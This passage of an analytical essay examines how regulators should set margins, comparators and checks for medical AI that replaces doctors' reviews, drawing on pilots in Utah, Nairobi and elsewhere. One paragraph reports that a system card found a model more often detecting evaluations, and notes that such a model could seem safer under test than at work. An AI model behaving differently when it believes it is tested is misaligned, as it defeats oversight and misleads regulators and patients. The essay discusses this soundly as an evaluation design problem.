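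Of these pass marks, the rule on hard stops comes closest to measuring harm, because it singles out the errors most likely to injure someone. If few patients trigger a hard stop, however, even a perfect record is weak evidence. The 95% figure is lower than either of Legion's, even though starting a treatment is harder than continuing one. It would allow 12 disagreements in 250 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 8%. The low stakes of mild acne may justify the lower figure, but the office has not explained how it chose it.

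The October launch also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that they will examine new proposals and that independent auditors will check companies' claims. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are also expected to publish the results that led to each change of phase, with the rate at which human reviewers disagree with one another as a baseline. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

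Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after its launch. Its first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office. Federal regulators have so far left the matter to Utah, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### How far the comparison with trainees goes

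*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls Doctronic's pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards. That seems right for phase one, but the comparison with trainees weakens as supervision is withdrawn.

Unlike a trainee doctor's supervisors, Doctronic's reviewers work for the party under review. Trainees also have to pass examinations that cover conditions they may not see for years, so a supervisor who watches a trainee handle 250 routine cases can assume a good deal about the unusual ones. With an AI system, those 250 cases may be most of what the regulator knows about how it treats real patients. Unlike a newly qualified doctor, an AI system can also change overnight if the company changes its software.

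The monthly checks in the last phase are also less protective than they sound. Suppose an update causes the AI to make a new kind of mistake, and doctors review a random 5% of renewals. On average, the AI will have made the mistake with 20 patients by the time a reviewer sees the first example. With a 10% sample, the average is ten patients. These averages don't depend on how common the mistake is, although a rare mistake will take longer to appear. They hold only if the reviewer recognises the mistake, which is unlikely if the necessary information is missing.

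A regulator could improve the odds by focusing review on riskier cases. Doctors could check every renewal of a blood thinner and very few renewals of vitamin D. After each software update, they could go back to checking every case for a few weeks. Utah already does something similar by sending complicated cases to a doctor, but it relies on the AI to identify them.

Staging also doesn't remove the need for a threshold, since someone still has to decide what the AI must show before it moves to the next stage. The threshold could come from any of the other three positions, which would require the AI to cause no more harm than ordinary renewals within a margin, to cause less harm than they do, or to keep harm below a fixed limit. Legion's pass marks are fixed limits on disagreement rather than harm. Staging adds a way to collect the evidence while a doctor can still intervene, and a chance to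 reverse the decision before the AI has treated very many people.

Reversing authorisation may be hard in practice. Once thousands of patients rely on a cheap renewal service and clinics have stopped setting aside time for renewals, sending every case back to a doctor could leave some people without their medicine. Automatic rules like Nolla's help because they don't depend on officials being willing to act each time. The company also needs enough doctors on call to handle all the cases at once.

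### Britain and the heart-failure agent

Britain may apply staged authorisation to medical AI more widely. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, published its recommendations on 10 September. They include staged rollout and continuous monitoring of new AI tools, and stronger enforcement powers for the medicines and devices regulator, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026).

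A provisional licence is one way to organise such a rollout. The regulator admits a product to limited use on stated conditions, and grants a full licence only if the evidence from that use is good enough. NICE's conditional clearance of DERM, the skin cancer system, resembles this. It has the same gap as Doctronic's agreement, because a clinic can drop the professional review once it feels confident, and nobody outside the clinic can check that decision. A provisional licence would be stricter only if the regulator specified at the start what the product had to achieve and what would happen if it fell short.

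In the United States, the federal research agency ARPA-H is funding a more ambitious system through a programme called ADVOCATE. The agency wants an AI agent that supports people with heart failure between appointments and calls in the human care team when necessary. It has selected teams to build the agent and aims for FDA authorisation. According to a contract notice on SamSearch (2026), the programme is also staged, with a 15-month second phase to study whether the agent works at scale.

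ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to assess both the technical performance of ADVOCATE's agent and what happens to patients. In contrast, the first published results from Doctronic's Utah pilot came from the company's own doctors and measured agreement. Evaluators also have more outcomes to count in heart failure than in prescription renewals, because heart failure patients whose condition worsens often end up in hospital.

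## Choosing the human comparator and checking that the test can detect harm

Supporters of the four positions disagree partly because they compare AI with different people. Those who favor non-inferiority usually compare it with the care patients get now, including long waits. Britain's rule for automated cars excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison. Even a regulator with a fixed limit needs a comparator if it wants to exempt systems that are safer than existing care.

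Suppose that an AI system checks people in a rural district for a serious disease and misses 8% of cases, and that the regulator allows a margin of 1 percentage point. The figures are invented, and the study is large enough to ignore chance:

| Comparator | Cases missed | D, in points | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 5% | 3 | Fails |
| A family doctor who uses the AI | 7.5% | 0.5 | Worse, but passes |
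| The average family doctor | 10% | −2 | Better |
| The care people would otherwise get | 22% | −14 | Better |
| No care | 40% | −32 | Better |

The fourth row assumes that 60% of the patients would see a family doctor and 40% would see nobody. The AI is the same in every row.

The fairest comparator is what would happen to the same patients if the regulator refused the AI. For a city clinic that wants to replace its specialists, the comparator is those specialists. For the rural district, it is the mixture in the fourth row. "No care", the comparator that makes a system look best, is right only for people who would otherwise get none.

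The family doctor who uses the AI is easy to overlook as a comparator. A hospital with enough staff can give them the system instead of replacing them, so the aided professional is a real alternative there. This would be a demanding comparison for DERM, the skin cancer system, because a professional's review is thought to catch extra cancers.

### What Microsoft let its doctors use

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

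The physicians who scored 36% could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without them scored 22%. If a wrong diagnosis is the harm, D is −47 points against the first group and −61 against the second. Access to references therefore changed D by 14 points, nearly as much as the widest margin that the FDA commonly accepts for an antibiotic. MAI-DxO scored so far above both groups that the verdict is the same with either. But a system that solved 30% of the cases would score higher than the physicians without references and lower than those with them.

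*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains why Microsoft restricted its doctors. The researchers told the 21 generalists they recruited not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the published cases are online and some search engines add AI-generated summaries. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the doctors, who scored 19.9%, the equivalent of a comparator drug given at too low a dose in a trial.

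Each case was an interactive simulation. The doctor or AI received two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with the full case file revealed only what the doctor or AI had asked for, and made up plausible results for tests that the original article didn't mention. Another language model compared the final diagnosis with the published one. Physicians checked 112 of its verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

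Generalists would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should have to match a single doctor or a whole hospital team. This test can't settle that question because the published diagnosis is normally the one the patient's doctors eventually reached, so a full team with enough time would almost automatically score close to 100%. The lone generalist is a good comparator for a remote clinic with one doctor, where the AI's advantage would be enormous, but a poor one for a teaching hospital.

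The journal's cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. In the Busan study of heart tracings, the AI was much better than the physicians at catching heart attacks but failed on false alarms. A set of cases like Microsoft's could have revealed only the AI's advantage at catching heart attacks.

Another weakness is the small number of doctors. The 21 generalists made 764 diagnoses, and the best of them scored 41%, about twice the average. When doctors differ that much, the precision of the human score depends more on the number of doctors than on the number of diagnoses. *AgentClinic*, another simulated test, had three physicians, who scored 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. That range is too wide to support a useful margin, and it includes the scores of eight of the 11 AI models in the same test, all of them now old.

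Other studies have used more realistic cases or more than one comparator. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, also in *Science*, that included real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, and the researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared an AI agent with four board-certified physicians and, separately, with a group of six ranging from a new graduate to a specialist with 15 years' experience. A hospital can look at the results for whichever group resembles its own staff.

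Microsoft plans to go further at Beth Israel, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examined the patients independently. These physicians will presumably be able to consult their usual references and colleagues, which would settle what the comparator may use.

### Clinicians with AI in Nairobi

The best evidence on how professionals perform with AI comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied about 40,000 visits to 15 of its clinics. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers in each clinic AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. The clinician still made every decision.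 A green tick meant no concern, a yellow bell meant advice that the clinician could ignore, and a red alert blocked the screen until the clinician acknowledged it.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues also report that about 18 visits with the tool prevented one diagnostic error, and about 14 prevented one treatment error. Together these figures imply the following rates:

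| Type of error | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | About 35% | About 29% |
| Treatment | About 55% | About 48% |

An AI system that worked alone and made diagnostic errors in 32% of visits would be 3 percentage points better than Penda's unaided clinicians and 3 points worse than its aided ones. The study had no group of patients treated by AI alone, so nobody knows how GPT-4o would have compared with either group of clinicians.

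Aided clinicians' performance also changes over time. In the first month, clinicians with the tool ended only slightly fewer visits with an unresolved red alert than clinicians without it, whose visits Penda checked by running the tool silently. The benefit grew after managers began coaching the clinicians with the tool and showing them how they ranked against their peers. During the study, the share of visits that triggered any red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes. A developer who compared its autonomous AI with aided clinicians in their first week would face a much easier test than one who waited two months.

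The 16% and 13% figures may overstate the gain for patients. The physicians rated written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the record more than the care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking and examination, where this is most likely. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. An AI judge may give higher ratings to care that follows an AI adviser's recommendations, which is a good reason to keep human raters.

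When a study tests professionals without AI and then retests them with it on the same cases, some of any improvement could come from having a second look. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 Chinese orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then saw an AI's suggestions and diagnosed the same cases again that day. Penda avoided this problem by randomly choosing which clinicians got the tool.

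### When the experts disagree about the answer

All these error rates depend on a reference standard, the method used to decide which answer was correct. The standard may be a biopsy for a suspected cancer, but for a chest X-ray it is often a vote among radiologists, who may split three to two.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat each expert as a biased coin that gives the correct answer with probability p, where the correct answer is whatever most experts say. A new expert of the same quality will therefore be "right" with probability p. If all the experts agree, p is close to 1, so a new expert scores nearly 100%, while someone who guesses between two answers scores 50%. If the experts split three to two, p is about 0.6, so the new expert scores about 60% and the guesser still scores 50%. The gap between them has shrunk from about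 50 percentage points to about 10.

A similar calculation applies to a safety margin. If the reference standard is wrong in a share e of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reader's, a reader whose true error rate is r will appear to have an error rate of

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r.

The observed difference between the AI and the professionals is therefore (1 − 2e) times the true difference. A reference standard that is wrong in 10% of cases shrinks the difference by a fifth, as happens in a drug trial when 10% of the patients in each group switch drugs. If it is wrong in 25% of cases, the difference is halved. In a trial of the usual size, an AI system whose true shortfall equals the margin would then pass about 37% of the time, instead of about 2.5% as it should.

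Elangovan and colleagues checked their model on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, using three other radiologists as test subjects. The three were right 95% of the time when the five agreed and 63% of the time when the five split three to two, close to the 60% that the model predicts for such a split.

The same X-rays show how disagreement among experts can hide a weak system. One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes, scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed findings and false alarms. When the experts agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. When the experts were split, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the AI models scored about 0.76. The radiologists lost their advantage because there was no longer a clear answer to get right, not because the models had become better at finding tubes.

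Earlier studies pooled the easy and disputed findings in this collection of X-rays and reported that AI performed at expert level, scoring 0.60 to radiologists' 0.62. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. A regulator could then apply the margin to the cases with a clear answer, where a shortfall is visible.

The cases on which experts disagree may be the ones where patients most need a good decision. Asking another expert to break the tie doesn't help much because, as Elangovan and colleagues point out, a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. Better information does help. For example, expert readers in the IDx-DR trial had wider and clearer photographs than the AI had, and the MASAI researchers followed up to see which women developed cancer.

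### A margin from the experts' own differences

Seizures in newborns often have no outward signs, so doctors look for them in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Experts disagree about when a seizure starts and ends, and no independent test can show who is right. Some researchers therefore use this disagreement as the margin. They count an AI as equivalent to an expert if it differs from the experts no more than the experts differ from one another.

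Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, examined several such tests. One of them works like this:

1. Treat one expert's labels as correct and score the other experts against them.
2. Record how much the other experts' scores differ.
3. Repeat with each expert as the reference, resampling the data many times to allow for chance.
4. Use the largest plausible gap between two experts as the margin.
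5. Score the AI in the same way, and pass it if its largest plausible shortfall is within that margin.

This test failed badly when Kljajic and colleagues tried it on simulated raters whose quality they knew. They created 116 sets of 30 raters, each with between 1 and 29 experts and the rest inaccurate. They scored each test on how well it separated the two kinds of rater, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a test that passes everybody scores 0.656. This one scored between 0.658 and 0.690, so it passed almost all of the bad raters. One weakness is that the widest gap sets the margin, so a single eccentric expert can make it easier for everyone else to pass. When the researchers added an extreme rater to one group of datasets, the test passed every non-expert.

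Kljajic and colleagues recommend a different test, which scored between 0.964 and 0.993. It measures how well the experts agree as a group using Fleiss' kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The AI then replaces each expert in turn, and it fails if the group's agreement falls too far on average.

A seizure detector from 2019 with public code failed this test. The test allowed kappa to fall by at most 0.077, but the cautious end of the detector's estimate was a fall of 0.176. The same detector had been classed as non-inferior in an earlier study that used a more lenient rule, even though the detector had missed about 27% of the seizure activity.

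The recommended test is much better at recognising a bad rater, but its margin is still strange because it equals the statistical uncertainty in the experts' own kappa, which shrinks as the study grows. With four times as many babies, the margin would be roughly half as wide. The FDA's M2, by contrast, doesn't change with the size of the trial. The margin of 0.077 was not based on the harm a missed seizure does to a baby. Kljajic and colleagues accept that evaluation statistics can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable, and they describe their test as a step before clinical trials, not a replacement for them.

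### Should disagreement buy a wider margin?

The argument for a wider margin, which is also the basis for ScreenTrustCAD's 15%, is that patients' risk already depends on which expert they get, so an AI that performs within the experts' range adds no new kind of risk.

Patients who see whichever doctor is available face the average risk of a missed diagnosis. Suppose that a hospital's doctors each miss between 5% and 15% of cases, and 10% on average. An AI that misses 15% is within the human range, but if it replaced all the doctors, every patient would get the equivalent of the worst one, and 50 more cases in every 1,000 would be missed.

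A margin based on disagreement also rewards a developer for choosing a poor panel. Tired or inexperienced reviewers disagree more, so the margin widens.

The formula for an unreliable reference standard implies that the margin should be narrower when experts disagree. If disagreement has halved the observed difference, a regulator that will tolerate a true shortfall of 2 points should set the margin at 1 point on the observed scale. Widening it to 3 points would allow a true shortfall of nearly 6.

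Wide disagreement is therefore usually a reason to look for a better reference standard or, if none can be found, to narrow the margin. The exception is when both options are acceptable, such as treating a mild condition now or waiting a month. Experts may split evenly on such a case, and it is sensible to count neither answer as a harm and leave the margin unchanged.

### Would the test notice a bad system?

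When an AI takes over a professional's check, assay sensitivity depends on how much harm the check prevents compared with no check, just as in a drug trial it depends on the comparator's effect over a placebo. The amount of harm prevented is the check's M1, and no margin should be larger than that.

For prescription renewals, M1 could be very small. Doctronic told Utah in its proposal that refills are often renewed without clinical contact, and the state's memorandum made a similar point about doctors covering for a colleague. Suppose that automatic approval of every request would harm 8 patients in 1,000, and that ordinary review by doctors reduces this to 7. In a large enough study with a margin of 2 per 1,000, an AI with a harm rate of 7.5 would pass, but so would automatic approval.

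A study would need about 117,000 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 8 and 7. Without such a study, a finding that the AI is no worse than ordinary renewal doesn't show that the AI does anything useful.

Agreement rates have the same weakness. If doctors would refuse 1 request in 100, the program that approves everything agrees with them 99% of the time. Under Legion Health's pass marks, it would have an 89% chance of passing the first stage and a 46% chance of passing the second. In simulations by Kljajic and colleagues, when seizures were rare, one popular measure of agreement stayed above 0.9 even for a detector that missed every seizure.

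Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of the AI's renewals, which suggests they were more careful than the doctors in the memorandum. Matching them would therefore be an achievement for an AI, and the state could find out how large an achievement by measuring patient outcomes under each kind of review.

Penda's results show that even a large study of patients can lack assay sensitivity. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the roughly 7,900 respondents whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the roughly 7,300 others. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 1.1, which would be somewhat wider if it accounted for patients of the same clinician having similar results.

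Suppose Penda wanted to withdraw the tool and asked whether its clinicians would do worse without it. With a margin of 1.5 points, Penda would conclude from the follow-up calls that they are non-inferior. Yet the physicians who read the records found about 6 more diagnostic errors per 100 visits among clinicians without the tool. Either most of those errors did little harm, or a phone call after eight days is too crude a measure to detect the harm. Most people who visit a primary care clinic feel better within a week whatever the clinician does, much as most patients with sinusitis recover with or without telithromycin.

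### Ways to check the test

A regulator could add invented dangerous requests to the queue, such as one from a patient on a blood thinner who reports black stools (a sign of internal bleeding), and count how many the AI and the doctors each catch. If only 1 real request in 200 is dangerous, it takes about 12,000 requests to collect 60 dangerous ones, whereas a regulator can write 60 in a few days. An AI that catches all 60 probably misses fewer than 5% of requests like them. The doctors' score matters just as much, because if they catch only half, an AI could match them and still miss half the dangerous requests.

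Airports already test their security screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants for a demonstration version of their product, so that officials can probe it for failures before launch, and for a list of the cases the company used in its own testing. Testing the doctors too, by planting invented cases in their queue, is still only a proposal, and it would need safeguards to stop an invented prescription from reaching a pharmacy. Planted errors also reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of.

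A deliberately weaker system could serve the same purpose as the placebo group in a three-group drug trial. The researchers might use an old model, or hide the patient's other medicines from the current one, and run it on the same cases. If the weak system also passes, the study could not have detected a bad AI, so the real system's good result is not evidence that it is safe. Kljajic and colleagues did this with simulated raters and found that the popular test passed nearly everyone. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study made a similar check with an imaginary doctor who did nothing. This doctor's rate of severe harm was much higher than the best AI's, which showed that the test could tell the two apart.

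Neither MASAI nor the Penda study included a weakened AI, and Utah's pilots don't have one. Adding one would take little work. Penda's silent mode shows that a system can run in the background of thousands of real visits without affecting patients, so even a bad system could be tested safely this way.

Measuring M1 directly would require a group with no review. This may be ethical for a few drugs. A regulator could let a random sample of antihistamine renewals go through automatically and compare those patients with patients whose requests a doctor had checked. Doing the same for blood thinners would be indefensible. MASAI came closest to this design by removing the second human reader from most mammograms, but a human still read every woman's mammogram. A no-review group for prescriptions is only an idea, although records of the emergency refills that pharmacists already supply without a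 doctor might provide a rough substitute.

Blinded reviewers are the most established remedy. Penda's raters judged both groups' work without knowing which group it came from, so the study produced an error rate for each. Utah's reviewers know that the recommendation they see came from the AI, and they can only agree or disagree with it. The state could estimate D if it mixed the AI's renewals with ordinary doctors' renewals and sent them all to outside physicians. The office expects companies to describe publicly the kinds of cases in which reviewers disagreed with the AI, which is more informative than the disagreement rate alone. Its baseline for how much human reviewers disagree with each other is less helpful, because two doctors who approve everything would never disagree.

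Researchers can also measure patient outcomes, provided the decision affects the outcome they choose. MASAI used interval cancers, which are suitable because a missed tumour eventually becomes apparent. For blood thinners, the outcome might be hospital admissions for bleeding or stroke. Utah's process lists fewer emergency visits among the benefits that companies can report each year, and the same records could reveal harm.

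All of these checks assume that the AI behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. A model that is more careful when it detects a test would look safer than it is, so planted cases should be indistinguishable from real ones. Evidence from ordinary work deserves more weight than a benchmark score because there is no test to detect.

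### Professions that seldom count outcomes

Such comparisons are unusually easy to make in medicine because hospitals record deaths, admissions and diagnoses. A lawyer who drafts a faulty will, by contrast, may never hear about it, because the fault emerges only after the client dies. A client who accepts a low settlement doesn't find out what a court would have awarded.

If a social worker leaves a child at home and the child is injured, the mistake may come to light. But if the social worker takes the child into care, nobody learns whether the child would have been safe at home. An AI that recommended removing far more children could therefore appear to make fewer mistakes than the social workers it replaced.

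Agreement with professionals is least informative in these fields, because nobody knows how often the professionals are right, but developers will be tempted to measure it because there is little else to measure. Planted cases are more promising. A test file can contain a will with an invalid signature, a claim that is about to expire, or a report of bruises on a baby too young to crawl, and most experts would agree on what a competent professional should notice. Regulators can also count errors that don't depend on opinion, such as missed court deadlines, citations of cases that don't exist, and legally required visits that nobody made. These checks cover only part of the job, so an AI that passed them would have shown only that it can be trusted with that part.

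## How large the margin should be and when to reset it

Once a regulator has chosen a comparator and a test, it still has to choose the size of the margin. It can derive the margin for a professional's check in much the same way as for a drug, provided it knows how much harm the check prevents.

### A worked margin

Suppose that doctors check every decision of a certain kind, and that a hospital wants an AI system to take over the check. Serious harm follows 0.20% of decisions with the doctors' check and 0.50% without any check. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The hospital could derive a margin in three steps:

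1. The estimated benefit of the check is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 percentage points.
2. The 95% confidence interval for that benefit runs from 0.24 to 0.36 points. The hospital takes the cautious end, 0.24, as M1, the whole benefit it can safely assume.
3. The hospital decides that the AI must preserve three quarters of M1. The margin, M2, is the remaining quarter: 0.24 / 4 = 0.06 points.

The number of decisions the study needs in each group is then roughly

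n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²,

where p is the harm rate expected in both groups and M is the margin, both written as proportions. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives an AI that is exactly as safe as the doctors an 80% chance of passing. With these figures,

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.0006² ≈ 87,000.

In a group of that size, about 174 patients would suffer serious harm under the doctors' check. If exactly 174 did, the AI would pass only with 188 or fewer harms.

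As with reteplase, halving the margin quadruples the study:

| Share of M1 preserved | Margin, in points | Extra serious harms allowed per million decisions | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 2,400 | 5,400 |
| Half | 0.12 | 1,200 | 22,000 |
| Three quarters | 0.06 | 600 | 87,000 |
| Seven eighths | 0.03 | 300 | 348,000 |

The formula assumes that the AI and the doctors are equally safe. The study would need about 46,000 decisions per group if the AI's true harm rate were 0.18% and about 205,000 if it were 0.22%, so a developer with a safer product would pay for a smaller study.

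### Which inputs are missing

The harm rate with the check is the easier of the two to find, but the hospital still has to define serious harm, follow thousands of patients after ordinary decisions, and decide which harms the decision caused. Few professions do this routinely, and in those that do, the rate can vary widely between workplaces, as undertriage did between the Californian emergency departments.

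The harm rate without the check is almost never known. A study would need about 74,000 decisions in each group to measure the check's benefit as precisely as in the example, and the doctors would have to leave one group unchecked. About 220 more patients would suffer serious harm, so no ethics committee should allow the study. The hospital would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as harm rates from places or periods without the check, where the patients may differ from its own.

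Poor evidence about the check makes the margin smaller, because the lower end of the interval moves towards zero. If the interval started at 0.08 points instead of 0.24, preserving three quarters would leave a margin of 0.02, and the study would need about 780,000 decisions per group. If it started below zero, the hospital could not derive a margin, just as the FDA could not derive one from the aspirin trials. The hospital could still decide directly how many extra harms it would tolerate, but passing the study would not show that the AI prevents any harm.

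The last input is the share of the benefit to preserve. This depends on what the hospital and its patients are willing to give up, so no study can determine it.

### Harm, money and different kinds of error

A margin that allows more harm in return for a saving puts a price on the harm. Suppose the AI saves $5 per decision and is right at the 0.06-point margin. Over a million decisions, it would save $5 million and cause 600 additional serious harms. The hospital would be accepting one additional serious harm for about every $8,300 it saved.

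If the same hospital normally spends up to $50,000 to prevent a serious harm, a consistent margin would be 5 / 50,000, or 0.01 percentage points. A study with that margin would need about 3.1 million decisions per group if the AI only matches the doctors, but an AI with a true harm rate of 0.15% could pass with about 76,000. If saving money is the only reason for the change, the hospital may in practice have to look for an AI that is clearly safer than the doctors.

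Adding different harms together also requires a judgement about how much each one counts. If 50 out of 1,000 patients were having a heart attack (an invented share), the error rates in the Busan study of heart tracings imply that the AI would miss 14 fewer heart attacks than the physicians but raise about 82 more false alarms. The AI would do less harm overall only if one missed heart attack counted for more than about six false alarms.

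Many doctors would accept that weighting, but somebody has to state it. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, a plain accuracy score gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight. In a weighted total, many small benefits can outweigh a few deaths, so each of the most serious harms should also have its own margin.

One way to avoid weighting the measures is to require a system to be within the margin on every measure and better on at least one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, use this rule to judge whether a new version of a medical AI may replace an old one. The rule is simple and hard to manipulate in a single comparison, but it can still fail over a series of comparisons.

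### Margins for particular groups

An average can hide serious harm to a small group of patients. If the AI in the example matches the doctors for 90% of patients, the harm rate for the other 10% could reach 0.80%, which is higher than with no check at all, before the overall increase exceeded 0.06 percentage points.

Giving the smaller group its own margin of 0.06 points would protect it, but the study would need 87,000 of its members on each side, which means 870,000 patients in total on each side if the hospital enrolled patients in proportion to their numbers. A rule that a hospital could feasibly apply would use the 0.06 margin for all patients together and hold each group to the M1 of 0.24, which at least shows that the AI is better for that group than no check. Testing the smaller group against M1 takes about 5,400 of its members on each side, and a study with 87,000 patients on each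 side would already include 8,700. The rule guarantees each group a minimum level of protection, but not equal protection.

Requiring an AI to pass a separate test for each of several groups makes even a good system more likely to fail by chance. If an AI is as safe as the doctors for each of five groups and has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only about a 33% chance of passing all five.

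Groups of patients also differ in their starting risk. Suppose that very ill patients suffer serious harm after 1.0% of decisions with the check and 2.5% without it, five times the rates for other patients. Preserving three quarters of the benefit would give them a margin of 0.30 points, or 30 extra harms per 10,000 decisions, compared with 6 for everyone else. Using the 0.06-point margin for both would give each extra harm equal weight, but testing it among the very ill would take about 431,000 decisions in each arm of the trial. Drug regulators choose between percentage points and ratios mainly by which is more stable. When the margin limits harm, the choice also determines whether the patients already at highest risk must accept the largest increase.

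### Consent

Some patients would knowingly accept the margin to avoid a long wait, but many never get the choice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that Poland waived consent in ACCEPT, a trial of AI in colonoscopy, partly because the AI was an approved device in routine use. The date of a patient's colonoscopy determined whether AI was used.

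That was reasonable in a trial where both options were ordinary care and a doctor performed every examination. It would be much harder to defend for a system that replaces the doctor and may cause up to 6 more serious harms per 10,000 decisions. Consent also means little if the hospital no longer employs anyone to make the check, because a patient who refuses the AI then gets no check at all.

### Who should choose

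In Europe, the choice of margin will fall largely to developers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the technical standards for the AI Act will change this, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and there is little scientific agreement on acceptable error rates. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but the researchers were unsure whether anyone was developing them. Developers know their systems best, but they gain from a wide margin.

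Another candidate is the organisation that uses the AI, which Cho and Sun (2026) give that role in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. In their case study, one AI answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Human experts grade a sample of the answers that passed, and a statistical test then determines how high the score must be for an answer to go out without review. The limit on errors among those answers was 5%. As the experts graded more answers, the share that the AI could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of about 1.2%. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released almost nothing.

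The method is a good way to enforce a limit once somebody has chosen it. But it takes the 5% as given, and the people who would suffer from the errors need not have any say in choosing that figure.

Professional bodies understand how errors affect patients, but their members may want a narrow margin to protect their jobs or a wide one to excuse their own mistakes. The 15% margin in the Stockholm mammography study came from the gap between strong and weak radiologists. That gap shows how much variation the profession tolerates, but not whether women should accept it.

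A regulator can enforce the margin it chooses and is publicly accountable for it. But it can also choose a margin because it makes studies affordable, as the FDA probably did when it set its limit of 1.8 for diabetes drugs.

Asking the public can turn a margin that lets the AI be slightly worse than the doctors into one that requires it to be better. In the Tianjin survey on the level of harm people would accept from self-driving cars, respondents wanted the cars to be four to five times as safe as humans. Applied to the hospital, that standard would mean a harm rate of at most 0.05%, so the AI would have to be at least 0.15 percentage points better than the doctors instead of at most 0.06 points worse. But survey answers of this kind are unstable. A panel that had several days to hear evidence about waiting lists, costs and errors would be a better guide.

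Each candidate for setting the margin is suited to a different part of the work. Professionals could define the harms and estimate what their own check achieves, a public panel could say how much harm it would accept in exchange for faster or cheaper care, and the regulator could use those answers to set the margin. The developer would then run the study without having chosen the margin itself. The regulator should set the margin before the study, because someone who picks it after seeing the results can always find one that the AI meets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly places the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks.

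### When each version follows the last

Developers change software far more often than companies change drugs. If the hospital compares each new version of its AI only with the previous one, each update may lose up to 0.06 points, which is the software version of biocreep. Four such updates could lose the whole 0.24, leaving the AI no better than having no check.

As with drugs, small losses are more likely to get through than large ones. In a study of the size worked out above, a version that is 0.02 points worse than the last has about a 46% chance of passing. If the developer proposed one such version every month, the AI would lose the whole 0.24 points in about 26 months. (It would be unusual for every update to make the system worse, but a developer might keep simplifying it to save money.)

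Repeated attempts add to the problem. If a developer submitted 40 different versions, each worse by exactly the margin and so with a 2.5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

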